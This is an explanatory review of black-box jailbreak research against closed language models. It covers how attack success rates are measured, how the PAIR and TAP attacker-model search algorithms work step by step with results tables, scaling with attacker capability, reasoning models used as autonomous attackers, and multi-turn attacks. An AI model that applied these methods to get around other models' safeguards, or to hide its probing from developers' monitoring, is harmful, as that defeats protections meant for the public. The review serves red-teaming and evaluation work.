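# Success rates and scaling of black-box jailbreaks against closed language models

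## Closed models, jailbreaks and how success is measured

A large language model produces text one piece (a token) at a time, choosing each from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. It computes these probabilities using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so outsiders can use the model only through an app or a programming interface (API). Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards exist to block. Since 2023, researchers have measured how often jailbreaks work on closed models. Their figures range from about 2% to nearly 100%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what they counted.

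### What a user can see and control

A chat app places the user's message inside a longer prompt, usually after a system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the model's developer or whoever built the app. The user can change only their own message, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

An API usually allows more. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that query access varies in how far the user can steer generation and how much information the user gets back. The user may be able to set the temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, or a logit bias, which makes particular tokens more or less likely. Some interfaces return several replies at once, or the log probabilities of the tokens in a reply. The user still cannot access the model's weights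 or internal activations. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own data. NIST counts this as control over the model, which goes beyond query access.

After its initial training on a large body of text, a language model does not consistently refuse harmful requests. Developers then train it on example replies and reward the kinds of reply that human raters prefer, including refusals of harmful requests. This makes refusals likely, but the withheld information usually remains in the model, and some wordings still elicit it. NIST traces manual jailbreak methods to two weaknesses. The model's tendency to follow instructions can conflict with its safety training, and that training does not cover some inputs that the model can still interpret correctly.

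Many developers add monitors, which are separate programs or models that check the model's inputs or outputs and can stop the exchange. An attacker then has to get past both the refusal training and the monitors, which may block an answer the model would otherwise give.

### Jailbreaks, black-box attacks and white-box attacks

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, write the attacker's task as a search. Given a harmful goal G, find a prompt P such that

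JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

Here LLM(P) is the reply of the target model, the model under attack, and JUDGE is the person, program or model that decides whether the reply fulfils the goal. Success therefore depends on the judge, and judges can disagree widely. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a success rate of 96.0% for one type of attack with keyword matching as the judge, and 2.7% with a language model as the judge.

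A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, states that the institute's testers found one for every system they tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. An ordinary success rate does not show whether an attacker has such a method. An attacker who succeeds on 80 of 100 requests may have used the same method each time or searched for a new prompt for each request, and can expect the next request to take little effort only in the first case.

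Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attack uses the target's weights, for example by computing gradients, which show how small changes to the input would make a given reply more or less likely. A black-box attack uses only the target's inputs and outputs. NIST classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows about the whole system, including its training data, with a range of gray-box attacks between the two. Attacks that use log probabilities are hard to classify because log probabilities come through the ordinary interface but carry more information than the text. Chao and colleagues list these attacks as a separate category on their leaderboard.

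Zou and colleagues gave an early demonstration of jailbreaking with gradients. Their algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient, appends a string of tokens, called a suffix, to a harmful request. It uses gradients to pick out promising single-token replacements, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. They optimized one suffix on 25 requests together. On 100 further requests, it succeeded 98% of the time against Vicuna-7B and 84% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, both of which have public weights.

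Suffixes computed on Vicuna and a related open model were then tested on closed models. At least one suffix worked for 86.6% of 388 requests on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, compared with 1.8% and 8.0% for the same requests without a suffix. On Claude 2 the figure was only 2.1%. These models are long out of date, but the experiment shows that an attacker can compute gradients on an open model and use the result against a closed one, with access only to the closed model's inputs and outputs. This makes it a black-box attack on the closed model, which anyone with an account can attempt.

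### Attack success rate and its budget

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, under a stated judge and budget:

ASR = (requests with at least one success) / (requests tried)

The definition has to include the query budget because the formula counts a success the same whether it took one query or the whole budget. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) makes this point and proposes a score that gives less weight to slow successes.

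He, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Fair ASR*, fix the budget instead. Their unit is the target call, one reply generated by the target model. Refusals and blocked replies count, as do the replies an attack collects while warming up, and a batch of five replies counts as five calls. For n requests, let sᵢ(B) be 1 if any of the first B replies on request i is a success, and 0 otherwise. Then

ASR@B = [s₁(B) + s₂(B) + … + sₙ(B)] / n

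He and colleagues chose target calls as their measure because every black-box attack has to make them and an outsider can count them, whereas the computation behind a closed model's reply is unknown. Developers can also ration calls through rate limits and account suspensions. The measure leaves out prompt length, the price of using the API and the labour of writing prompt templates by hand, and they have not yet extended it to multi-turn conversations.

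ASR@B never falls as the attempt budget B grows, so a high value may reflect an effective attack or just many attempts. The per-attempt break rate, the share of single attempts that succeed, helps distinguish the two. Suppose an attack makes 20 attempts on each of ten requests, or 200 target calls, and succeeds exactly once on each of three requests and never on the rest. ASR@20 is 3/10, or 30%, while the per-attempt break rate is 3/200, or 1.5%.

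Neither number determines the other. If all three successes had fallen on the same request, the per-attempt rate would still be 1.5% but the ASR would be 10%. If every attempt on every request had the same independent 1.5% chance, the expected ASR@20 would be 1 − (1 − 0.015)^20, about 26%, and the expected ASR@100 about 78%. Real requests differ in difficulty, so these figures are only a rough reference, but they show how a model that refuses more than 98% of attempts can still comply at least once with most requests in a test set if each is repeated enough times. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect without using an attack. They sampled 100 replies to each unaltered harmful request from open-weight models, and for half of the requests a language model judged at least one reply a success.

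The rate that matters depends on the attacker. An attacker who wants one answer and won't be stopped cares about ASR at a large budget, but one who expects the developer to close the account after a few dozen failures cares much more about the per-attempt rate, because 197 of the 200 calls in the example failed and left a trace.

Published figures do not always use the per-request definition. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) defines ASR as the percentage of test cases (individual attack prompts) that elicit the behaviour. This equals the share of requests broken when each request has one prompt, but is closer to a per-attempt rate when each has many. Other researchers apply a stricter test of whether the same prompt works repeatedly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) warns that ASR can drop sharply when the number of evaluations rises from one to ten, because some prompts pass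 a single evaluation by luck.

### The requests behind the percentages

Three public sets supply most of the requests. Zou and colleagues built AdvBench to test their suffixes. It has 500 harmful instructions according to their paper but 520 in the released data, as *SEMA* (2026) notes. HarmBench, from Mazeika and colleagues, has 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only. Many later studies use only the 200 text behaviours classed as "standard". JailbreakBench, from Chao and colleagues, pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic, to catch models that refuse too much.

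The sets overlap. JailbreakBench takes 18 of its requests from AdvBench and 27 from HarmBench and a competition that preceded it, so results on different sets are not wholly independent. Some requests are also nearly identical. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) describes a pool drawn mainly from AdvBench, HarmBench and a third set, StrongREJECT, in which a similarity filter removed 183 near-duplicates, leaving 875 requests. A prompt that works on one request will probably work on a near-duplicate, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of requests suggests.

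Small sets also make ASR imprecise. With 100 requests, a measured 50% has a margin of about ten percentage points either side from sampling error alone, so gaps of a few points between methods mean little. An average over many kinds of harm can also mislead, since developers do not defend against all of them equally. The UK AI Security Institute found jailbreaks much easier to obtain outside biological misuse, which is among the most heavily defended domains. A high ASR on a general set is therefore weak evidence about the requests that developers guard against most closely.

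### Why the query-only rate matters

A thief who copies the weights of a closed model can run the copy privately and has little need for jailbreaks. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) sorts current safeguards into model-level measures (filtering the training data, and later training such as refusal training), deployment-level measures (monitoring and access control) and governance-level measures (evaluations before release). Monitoring and access control run on the developer's servers, so they don't protect a stolen copy. The UK AI Security Institute observes that basic techniques cheaply remove refusals once someone holds the weights. That leaves data filtering, which limits what the model learned in the first place. RAND, the US research organisation, says theft of the weights gives an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them".

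Someone who has stolen a model's weights might still want to attack the deployed version, since it runs on the developer's hardware and may have access to customers' data and tools. MITRE's *Full AI Model Access*, an entry in a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, describes how an attacker with full access can craft and test attacks offline, where they are hard to detect. MITRE's *Verify Attack* adds that testing this way can keep queries to a minimum. With the weights, the thief may also find prompts that a search through text alone would miss.

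Both advantages matter only to the extent that they improve on what anyone with an account can already do. He et al. tested their own method on an August 2025 version of GPT-5, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests and at most 20 calls to the target model for each. GPT-4o acted as judge, and only a score of 5 on its rubric counted as a success. The method succeeded on 85% of the requests and averaged 7.19 calls per request with each failure counted as 20 calls, so the successes took about five calls each. On these requests and with this judge, a perfect white-box attack could have raised the success rate by only 15 percentage points and spared the attacker about four visible failures per success.

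The same method succeeded on 46% of the requests against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a variant succeeded on 57%, so stolen weights could in principle have raised the success rate much more on that model.

### What attackers can scale

Most of the evidence on scaling comes from four families of black-box method, which scale in different ways. In attacker-model search, a second language model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. This search can be scaled up by running more rounds or using a stronger attacker model. Many-shot jailbreaking places example exchanges, called shots, in the prompt before the real request, and scales with the number of shots, up to the target's input limit. Best-of-N sampling sends up to N randomly altered versions of one request and succeeds if any of them works, so it scales with the number of attempts. Human red-teaming, in which authorized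 people attack a system to find its weaknesses, scales with the number of people, their skill and the hours they spend.

Fixed, handwritten templates have no such quantity. He et al. ran each template once at temperature zero, so a method with eight templates ended after eight calls.

Counting calls to the target model compares some of these families fairly but makes others look more efficient than they are. A prompt counts as one call whether it contains no shots or hundreds, and even if an expert took a week to write it.

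## Using one language model to attack another (PAIR and tree of attacks)

Writing jailbreaks by hand takes time and skill, and the gradient search of Zou and colleagues requires access to a model's weights. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, October 2023) avoided both requirements by having a second language model write the prompts. Its algorithm, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), only sends text to the target model and reads the replies. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, December 2023) extended PAIR into Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which explores several lines of attack at once and discards unpromising prompts. The closed models in both studies are long out of date, but researchers still run PAIR as a standard test, so there are results for later models too.

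### How PAIR works

PAIR involves three models: an attacker model, the target model and a judge. The researcher gives the attacker model a harmful request and standing instructions that describe its task. One round then has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt P.
2. The target model receives P and generates a reply R.
3. The judge reads P and R and returns a score S.
4. If S counts as a success, the algorithm stops and returns P. If not, it adds P, R and S to the attacker model's conversation history, and the next round begins.

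Every call to the target model opens a new conversation, so the target receives only the current prompt. The attacker model receives the whole history of failed attempts, and before each new prompt it writes a short assessment of why the last one failed and what to change.

A chain of such rounds is called a stream. PAIR runs N streams of at most K rounds each, so it makes at most N × K target calls per request. In the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues use 30 streams of three rounds, or at most 90 calls. The streams do not share their histories. Each stream uses one of three versions of the attacker model's instructions, and each version is built around a different style of persuasion.

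PAIR uses many short streams because of an experiment in which Chao and colleagues let streams run for up to 12 rounds and recorded when each success occurred. Most successes came in the first or second round, and further rounds added less and less. Performance dropped beyond about 50 rounds because the attacker model got stuck repeating itself. The attacker model writes the first prompt of a stream before it has any feedback, so a good part of PAIR's success comes from drawing many fresh prompts, and the "iterative refinement" in its name contributes less than one might expect.

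### What "twenty queries" counts

The twenty queries in the PAIR paper's title are an average over successful attacks only, which excludes requests that used up the whole query budget without success. In the 2023 experiments, PAIR's successful attacks needed an average of 15.6 target calls on GPT-3.5 and 16.6 on GPT-4.

Leaving out failed requests greatly lowers the average number of calls per success. In one experiment from the 2024 revision, PAIR attacked the open model Vicuna with 100 requests and succeeded on 88, using 10.0 calls per success, or 880 in total. The 12 failures would have used 90 calls each, or 1,080 in total. Including them, the attack made about 1,960 calls, or 22 per success, and more than half went to the failed requests.

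Mehrotra and colleagues reran PAIR and averaged the number of calls over failed requests as well as successful ones, because someone with a new set of requests would have to send the calls for both. On GPT-4, they measured an average of 39.6 calls per request. They attribute the higher counts mainly to including failures, though the attacker model's randomness and changes to the hosted models may also have affected their results.

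The published average of 10 calls fits streams that run one after another or in small batches. It cannot describe 30 streams running at once, since the first round alone would make 30 calls. An attacker who ran them all at once to save time would make more calls than the published average.

The query count covers only calls to the target. Each round also needs one call to the attacker model and one to the judge, so twenty queries means about sixty model calls. With the open-weight model Mixtral as attacker and Vicuna as target, Chao and colleagues reported an average cost of about three cents and an average time of 34 seconds.

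### PAIR's original results

The 2023 experiments used 50 requests from AdvBench, which Chao and colleagues selected by hand to avoid near-duplicates (24 requests in the full set ask how to build a bomb). Vicuna-13B was the attacker model. GPT-4 was the judge and scored replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. PAIR succeeded on 60% of the requests against GPT-3.5, 62% against GPT-4 and 72% against Google's PaLM-2. It succeeded on 6% (three requests) against each of Claude Instant 1 and Claude 2. Among open models, it succeeded on every request against Vicuna but only 10% against Llama-2.

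For the 2024 revision of their paper, Chao and colleagues switched to the 100 requests of JailbreakBench and used Mixtral as the attacker model. The judge was Llama Guard, which Meta trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. The attack success rate (ASR) was 51% on GPT-3.5, 48% on GPT-4 and 73% on Gemini Pro. It fell to 4% on Llama-2 and was again low on the Claude models. Chao and colleagues attribute these low rates to the extensive safety training of Llama-2 and Claude.

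The requests, the attacker model and the judge all changed between the two versions, and any of these changes could account for the 14-point gap, so the lower figure does not show that GPT-4 had become safer.

The revision also varied the parts of PAIR, always with Vicuna as the target. The choice of attacker model mattered most for the number of calls:

| Attacker model | ASR | Target calls per success |
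|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 88% | 10.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 78% | 20.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69% | 28.6 |

GPT-3.5 was the largest of the three by the paper's parameter counts, but it did worst. Chao and colleagues suggest that this was because its safety training got in the way and because it was harder to make the model follow the required output format.

Another experiment tested PAIR with parts of the attacker model's instructions removed. Without worked examples, the ASR fell from 93% to 76%, and the jailbreaks became more direct and less inventive. Without the written self-assessment, it fell to 87%, a drop too small to rely on. The full version of PAIR scored 93% in this experiment and 88% in the comparison of attacker models, apparently with the same attacker and target, so two runs can differ by five points by chance alone.

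### How TAP adds branching and pruning

Mehrotra and colleagues saw two weaknesses in PAIR. All of its streams start from the same empty history, so many of the first prompts follow nearly the same strategy. Most of the attacker model's prompts were also off-topic, meaning that they no longer asked for the information in the original request. A reply to such a prompt cannot be a success, so the call to the target model is wasted. Once an off-topic prompt entered the history, the next prompt was considerably more likely to be off-topic too.

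TAP therefore arranges the search as a tree. The root holds the original request, and every other node holds one prompt together with the history that led to it. Three numbers set the size of the tree: the branching factor b, the maximum width w and the maximum depth d. Each round has four steps:

1. Branch. For every leaf (a node at the current edge of the tree), the attacker model writes b new prompts using that leaf's history.
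2. Prune by topic. The judge model compares each new prompt with the original request, and the algorithm deletes those that ask for something else. The target model never receives them.
3. Query and score. The algorithm sends the remaining prompts to the target model, and the judge scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. Prune by score. If more than w leaves remain, the algorithm keeps the w leaves with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

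With a branching factor of b = 1 and no pruning, TAP reduces to a single PAIR stream. Each branch keeps its own history, so TAP can develop different strategies in parallel and use the scores to focus on the better ones.

Mehrotra and colleagues set b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10. If pruning by topic removed nothing, the first round would make 4 target calls, the second 16 and each of the remaining eight 40, for a total of 340. They give a simpler upper bound of b × w × d = 400.

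### One run, counted in calls

The following run is invented, but it follows the algorithm with those settings. It succeeds on the third target call of round four.

| Round | Leaves at start | Prompts written | Deleted as off-topic | Target calls | Leaves kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 12 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 28 | 12 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 18 | 3 | search ends |

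The width limit first applies in round three, when 16 leaves remain and the algorithm deletes the six with the lowest scores. In round four, 22 prompts pass the topic check, but the search ends after three of them.

The developer of the target model would see 29 calls, of which 28 failed. To produce those calls, the attacker model wrote 84 prompts. The judge model checked whether each prompt was on topic and scored the 29 replies. Without the topic check, the first three rounds alone would have required 4 + 16 + 40 = 60 target calls. TAP therefore moves much of the work from the target model, where the developer can see it, to models that the attacker controls or rents elsewhere.

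Prompts within a round do not depend on each other, so an attacker can save time by sending them all at once. This run would then have made 48 calls to the target model.

### TAP's results

Mehrotra and colleagues compared TAP with PAIR on the same 50 AdvBench requests. Both methods used Vicuna-13B as the attacker model and GPT-4 as the judge, and only a score of 10 counted as a success. The mean numbers of calls below include calls made for requests where the attack failed.

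| Target model | TAP: ASR | TAP: mean calls | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: mean calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76% | 23.1 | 56% | 37.7 |
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| PaLM-2 | 98% | 16.2 | 86% | 27.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 96% | 12.4 | 81% | 11.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B (open) | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

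On most closed models, TAP broke more requests than PAIR with fewer calls. Claude 3 Opus is an exception, because TAP broke 60% of the requests but averaged more than twice as many calls as PAIR. PAIR averaged exactly 60.0 calls on Llama-2, where it never succeeded, which implies that it stopped at 60 calls per request, while TAP could make several hundred. Some of TAP's advantage on Claude may therefore come from its larger budget, and measuring how much would require a comparison at equal budgets.

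The choice of judge also affects the comparison. Mehrotra and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrongly counted a reply as a success 13% of the time and never missed a real one. Both attacks stop at the first reply that GPT-4 scores as a 10, so they tend to select its mistakes. TAP's lead on GPT-4 Turbo was 40 points with GPT-4 as the judge but 18 when the researchers judged the replies themselves, without knowing which method had produced them, so the table overstates TAP's advantage.

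With only 50 requests, sampling error alone can shift a measured success rate by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. Mehrotra and colleagues also generated 123 new requests after they had finished designing the method, and report similar results on them. The new requests are variants of the original 50, so they are better for checking whether the method was tuned to particular wordings than for testing it on new kinds of harm.

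Some of the prompts that TAP found also worked on other models. Of 42 prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 Turbo, 34 also jailbroke GPT-4o and 24 jailbroke GPT-4, but only 6 jailbroke Claude 3 Opus and none jailbroke Llama-2. These counts are generous because the judge scored each case ten times and a single positive score counted as a success. Each prompt is also specific to one request, so even one that works on many models is not a universal jailbreak.

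Mehrotra and colleagues also placed Llama Guard behind each target model, where it replaced unsafe replies with a fixed refusal. TAP's success rate went from 90% to 84% on GPT-4, from 94% to 96% on GPT-4o and from 60% to 44% on Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-4o the mean number of calls tripled to 50.0. The filter was in place while TAP searched, so TAP could look for prompts whose replies got past it. Chao and colleagues had run a test that was easier on the defences, sending defended models the prompts that PAIR had found on undefended ones. On GPT-4, a defence that randomly alters the prompt several times cut the success rate from 48% to 25%, and a filter for unnatural text cut it to 40%. A new search against those defences might have succeeded more often.

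### What branching and pruning each add

To separate the two ideas, Mehrotra and colleagues removed one at a time and attacked GPT-4 Turbo again:

| Version | ASR | Mean calls |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| Without pruning by topic | 72% | 55.4 |
| Without branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching is a single chain, which makes far fewer calls per run. To compensate, it was run up to 40 times per request, and a request counted as a success if any run worked. It still succeeded on 18 fewer of the 50 requests than full TAP, a gap too large to be explained by sampling error. Its 48% success rate is close to the 44% that PAIR reached on the same model with 47.1 calls. Pruning alone seems to reduce the number of calls a PAIR-like search needs without making it much more successful.

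Removing the topic check more than doubled the number of calls, yet lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points. Mehrotra and colleagues attribute the drop to the width limit, which keeps only ten prompts at a time. Without the check, enough off-topic prompts can displace all the on-topic ones, because an on-topic prompt that is refused scores no better than an off-topic prompt with an irrelevant answer, and the algorithm breaks ties arbitrarily. The drop amounts to only six requests, so the evidence that the check saves calls is stronger than the evidence that it raises the success rate. GPT-4 Turbo was the only target model in this experiment.

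### Where both methods fail

PAIR and TAP get feedback only from the target model's replies and the judge's scores. If the target gives much the same refusal to every prompt, every score is 1. The attacker model can still try new approaches, but nothing in the history indicates which are better. TAP's second pruning step also stops helping, because all the leaves are tied and it keeps ten arbitrarily. Both methods then amount to repeated sampling from whatever strategies the attacker model produces.

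The results on Llama-2 fit this account. TAP got the model to comply with two of 50 requests, and PAIR with none. TAP averaged 66.4 calls to Llama-2, about a fifth of the 340 that ten full rounds would allow, so the topic check must have removed most of the prompts before they reached the model. However, neither study separates uniform refusals from very frequent ones, and a model that almost never complies will defeat both algorithms even if it words each refusal differently.

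The attack can also fail because the attacker model refuses to write jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues considered Llama-2 as the attacker but rejected it because it often refused even harmless prompts. They chose Vicuna, which derives from Llama-2 but has fewer restrictions. Mehrotra and colleagues note that the judge must not refuse either, since it has to read harmful prompts and replies to score them.

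This requirement limited both methods. The most capable models of the time had the strongest safety training, so the researchers used small open models to attack much larger closed ones. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes one workaround, which is to jailbreak a model first and then use it as the attacker.

### PAIR against later closed models

In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) ran PAIR as one of 46 tests on 121 language models. They queried the closed models through an API service and left the providers' content filters on, so the results describe the systems customers used. The last runs on the closed models were in November and December 2025.

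Deniz and colleagues score each model by the percentage of responses that pass the test, so a higher score means a more robust model. For PAIR, the score is presumably the percentage of requests on which the attack failed, which would make 100 minus the score an attack success rate. The attack's budget is unknown, however, because they do not give the attacker model, the number of streams or the depth. The judge was GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

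The short model names in their results can be misleading. For example, "Claude-4.5" is Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model in its family. The table gives the exact versions and adds scores from a second test, which applies a fixed set of known jailbreak techniques without adapting them to the model's replies.

| Name in aiXamine | Model tested | PAIR score | Fixed-technique score |
|---|---|---|---|
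| Claude-4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 96 | 99.5 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | 75 | 98.8 |
| Claude-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 41 | 99.1 |
| Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 99.1 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 4 Fast | 23 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 3 | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 20 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 5 | 84.2 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | 0 | 68.4 |

On this reading, PAIR, an algorithm from 2023, still succeeded on 80% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 62% to Grok 4.1 Fast, but only 4% to Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly all the PAIR scores are whole numbers, which suggests that each model was tested on about 100 requests. With a sample that size, the three-point difference between Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4.1 Fast could be sampling error, but the gap between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview is far too large for that.

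Where the table has more than one generation from the same developer, the newer models did better. Anthropic's small models rose from 41 to 96, and xAI's from 0 to 23 to 38. OpenAI's score rose from 5 for GPT-4o to 75 for GPT-5 mini. The differences between developers are just as large, so a model's release date is a poor predictor of its score. Most of these models are small or fast versions, and the flagship models in the same families may score differently.

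The figure for GPT-4o also shows how much the set-up matters. Mehrotra and colleagues measured a 78% success rate for PAIR on the May 2024 version, while the aiXamine score implies 95%. The two studies used different judges, and the older one limited replies to 150 tokens while the newer one allowed up to 2,048. OpenAI may also have changed the model in between.

The last column shows how much an attack can gain from adapting. Gemini 3 Flash Preview resisted 95% of the fixed techniques but only 20% of PAIR's attacks, and Grok 4 Fast shows almost the same pattern. Developers can train a model against known techniques, but PAIR writes new prompts for each request. Plain refusal tests are even less informative about resistance to PAIR. GPT-4o scored 97.5 and Grok 3 mini 94.0 on a group of tests that mostly send harmful requests without a sophisticated attack, yet PAIR succeeded on nearly every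 request against both models.

Deniz and colleagues found that models that resisted jailbreaks better also tended to refuse more harmless requests (across all the models, the correlation between jailbreak resistance and willingness to answer was −0.39). GPT-oss-120B scored 88 against PAIR but answered only 15% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench, a set of questions that resemble unsafe ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 81% of the same questions, so a model can resist PAIR without refusing everything that looks suspicious.

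## Stronger attacker models and longer conversations

PAIR and TAP used small open models as attackers because stronger ones tended to refuse. Researchers have since avoided this problem by fine-tuning open-weight models not to refuse, or by using reasoning models, which plan in a hidden draft before they reply. Many newer attacks also send the target several messages in one conversation, whereas PAIR starts a new conversation for every prompt.

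### The capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a better attacker model helps, using more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The 22 attackers were open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. The 29 targets included unmodified open models and closed ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3.

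Each pair was scored on the first 50 HarmBench requests, and each attack could make about 25 calls to the target per request. Open targets were tested with up to four attacks: PAIR, TAP, a set of one-shot persuasion prompts, and Crescendo, which leads up to the harmful request over several turns. Closed targets were tested with only PAIR and TAP. A classifier not used in the attacks judged every reply, and each pair's ASR is that of its most successful attack.

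The study measured capability by score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from physics to law. The attackers scored between 15% and 62%, and their average attack success rate rose almost linearly with their score (rank correlation above 0.84).

To predict the ASR for a particular pair, Panfilov and colleagues convert percentages to log-odds, using the function logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). They then fit a straight line for each target:

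gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(ASR) = k × gap + b

Converted back to percentages, the line becomes an S-shaped curve:

ASR = 1 / (1 + e^−(k × gap + b))

The slope k sets how quickly success rises as the attacker improves. The intercept b sets the ASR when attacker and target have the same score, so a target with strong safeguards has a low b.

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, k is 1.18. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 scores 46% on MMLU-Pro and the 72-billion-parameter version scores 62%, a difference of 0.65 in log-odds. Switching from the smaller attacker to the larger one should therefore multiply the odds of success by e^(1.18 × 0.65), or about 2.2. If the smaller model succeeded on 20% of requests, the larger one would succeed on about 35%. This estimate is rough because the line explains less than half of the variation in log-odds for this target.

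When the target is more capable than the attacker, the gap is negative and the predicted ASR falls towards zero. Panfilov and colleagues found that it never exceeded 20% when the gap was below −3.5. However, a gap that large separates, for example, an attacker scoring 15% from a target scoring 85%, on a benchmark where random guessing gets about 10%. The strongest attacker in the study would have a gap of only about −1.2 against the same target. The 20% ceiling is therefore weak evidence about attackers who can download a good open-weight model.

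Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. They assume that a human expert would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. A target would have to score about 99.7% for the gap to reach −3.5, and a few flawed exam questions could change the gap substantially at scores that high. People also reuse tricks that worked on earlier requests, which the four attacks in the study do not do. The forecast decline is plausible, but the curve gives little basis for predicting when it will happen.

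General capability is also an imperfect measure of how well a model jailbreaks others. Attackers' success correlated more closely with their scores in social-science subjects than with those in science and engineering, which may mean that persuasion matters more than technical knowledge. Training a small model specifically to attack can also make up for its size. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated, describes one-billion-parameter attackers that learned to jailbreak much larger models through reinforcement learning. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not capture such attackers, but note that attackers trained against one model often work poorly against newer ones.

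### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers without removing their refusals. Each attacker received one harmful request and instructions that explained how to handle refusals and suggested persuasion strategies. It then held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets without further human help. The attackers did not seem to succeed when given only a brief order to jailbreak the target.

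The test used 70 requests in seven categories and produced 2,520 conversations containing 25,200 replies. Three language models scored each reply from 0 to 5. Only a 5, meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow, counted as a success.

The study's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if at least one reply scored a 5 in any of the 36 pairings of attacker and target, so each request had 360 chances to succeed. The share of individual replies that scored a 5 was far lower, ranging from 2.31% for requests about drugs to 7.89% for those about cybercrime.

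The results for individual targets are more informative, although they still pool all four attackers and so allow 40 replies per request:

| Target | Requests broken by at least one attacker |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Success rates varied almost as much between attackers. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of the requests against at least one target, Grok 3 Mini on 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71%, but Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, and sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes withdrew from a conversation after succeeding because it identified the content as harmful.

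In one control experiment, Hagendorff and colleagues sent the requests directly to the targets. Even DeepSeek-V3, the target with the most top-scoring answers, gave them for only about 4% of requests. In a second experiment, they used DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, as the attacker on ten of the requests, and only four of 900 replies scored a 5. They conclude that reasoning is essential for high success rates. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one non-reasoning attacker, especially since conversations led by Qwen3 235B, which does reason, had a lower average harm score (0.55) than those led by DeepSeek-V3 (0.89). Reasoning seems to help, but an attacker also has to stay in its role and hide its purpose.

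### Why several turns can succeed where one fails

A model's reply depends on the whole conversation, so an attacker can spread a harmful aim over several messages that each look harmless on their own. Refusal training works most reliably when a single message states the harmful aim openly. The target's earlier replies also become part of its input, and it may be less likely to refuse the next step once it has accepted a premise or supplied background information. The attacker can also read each reply and adjust the next message.

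A longer conversation also gives the attacker more attempts, and the effect of extra attempts can be hard to separate from the effect of context. *ADVERSA* (2026) describes a small test on Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with five conversations each. The attacks succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, but three of them succeeded in the first round, before any context had built up. The other success, the only one against GPT-5.2, followed an earlier refusal. The attacker model refused to write three of the messages meant for Gemini, so Gemini may be less resistant than its results suggest.

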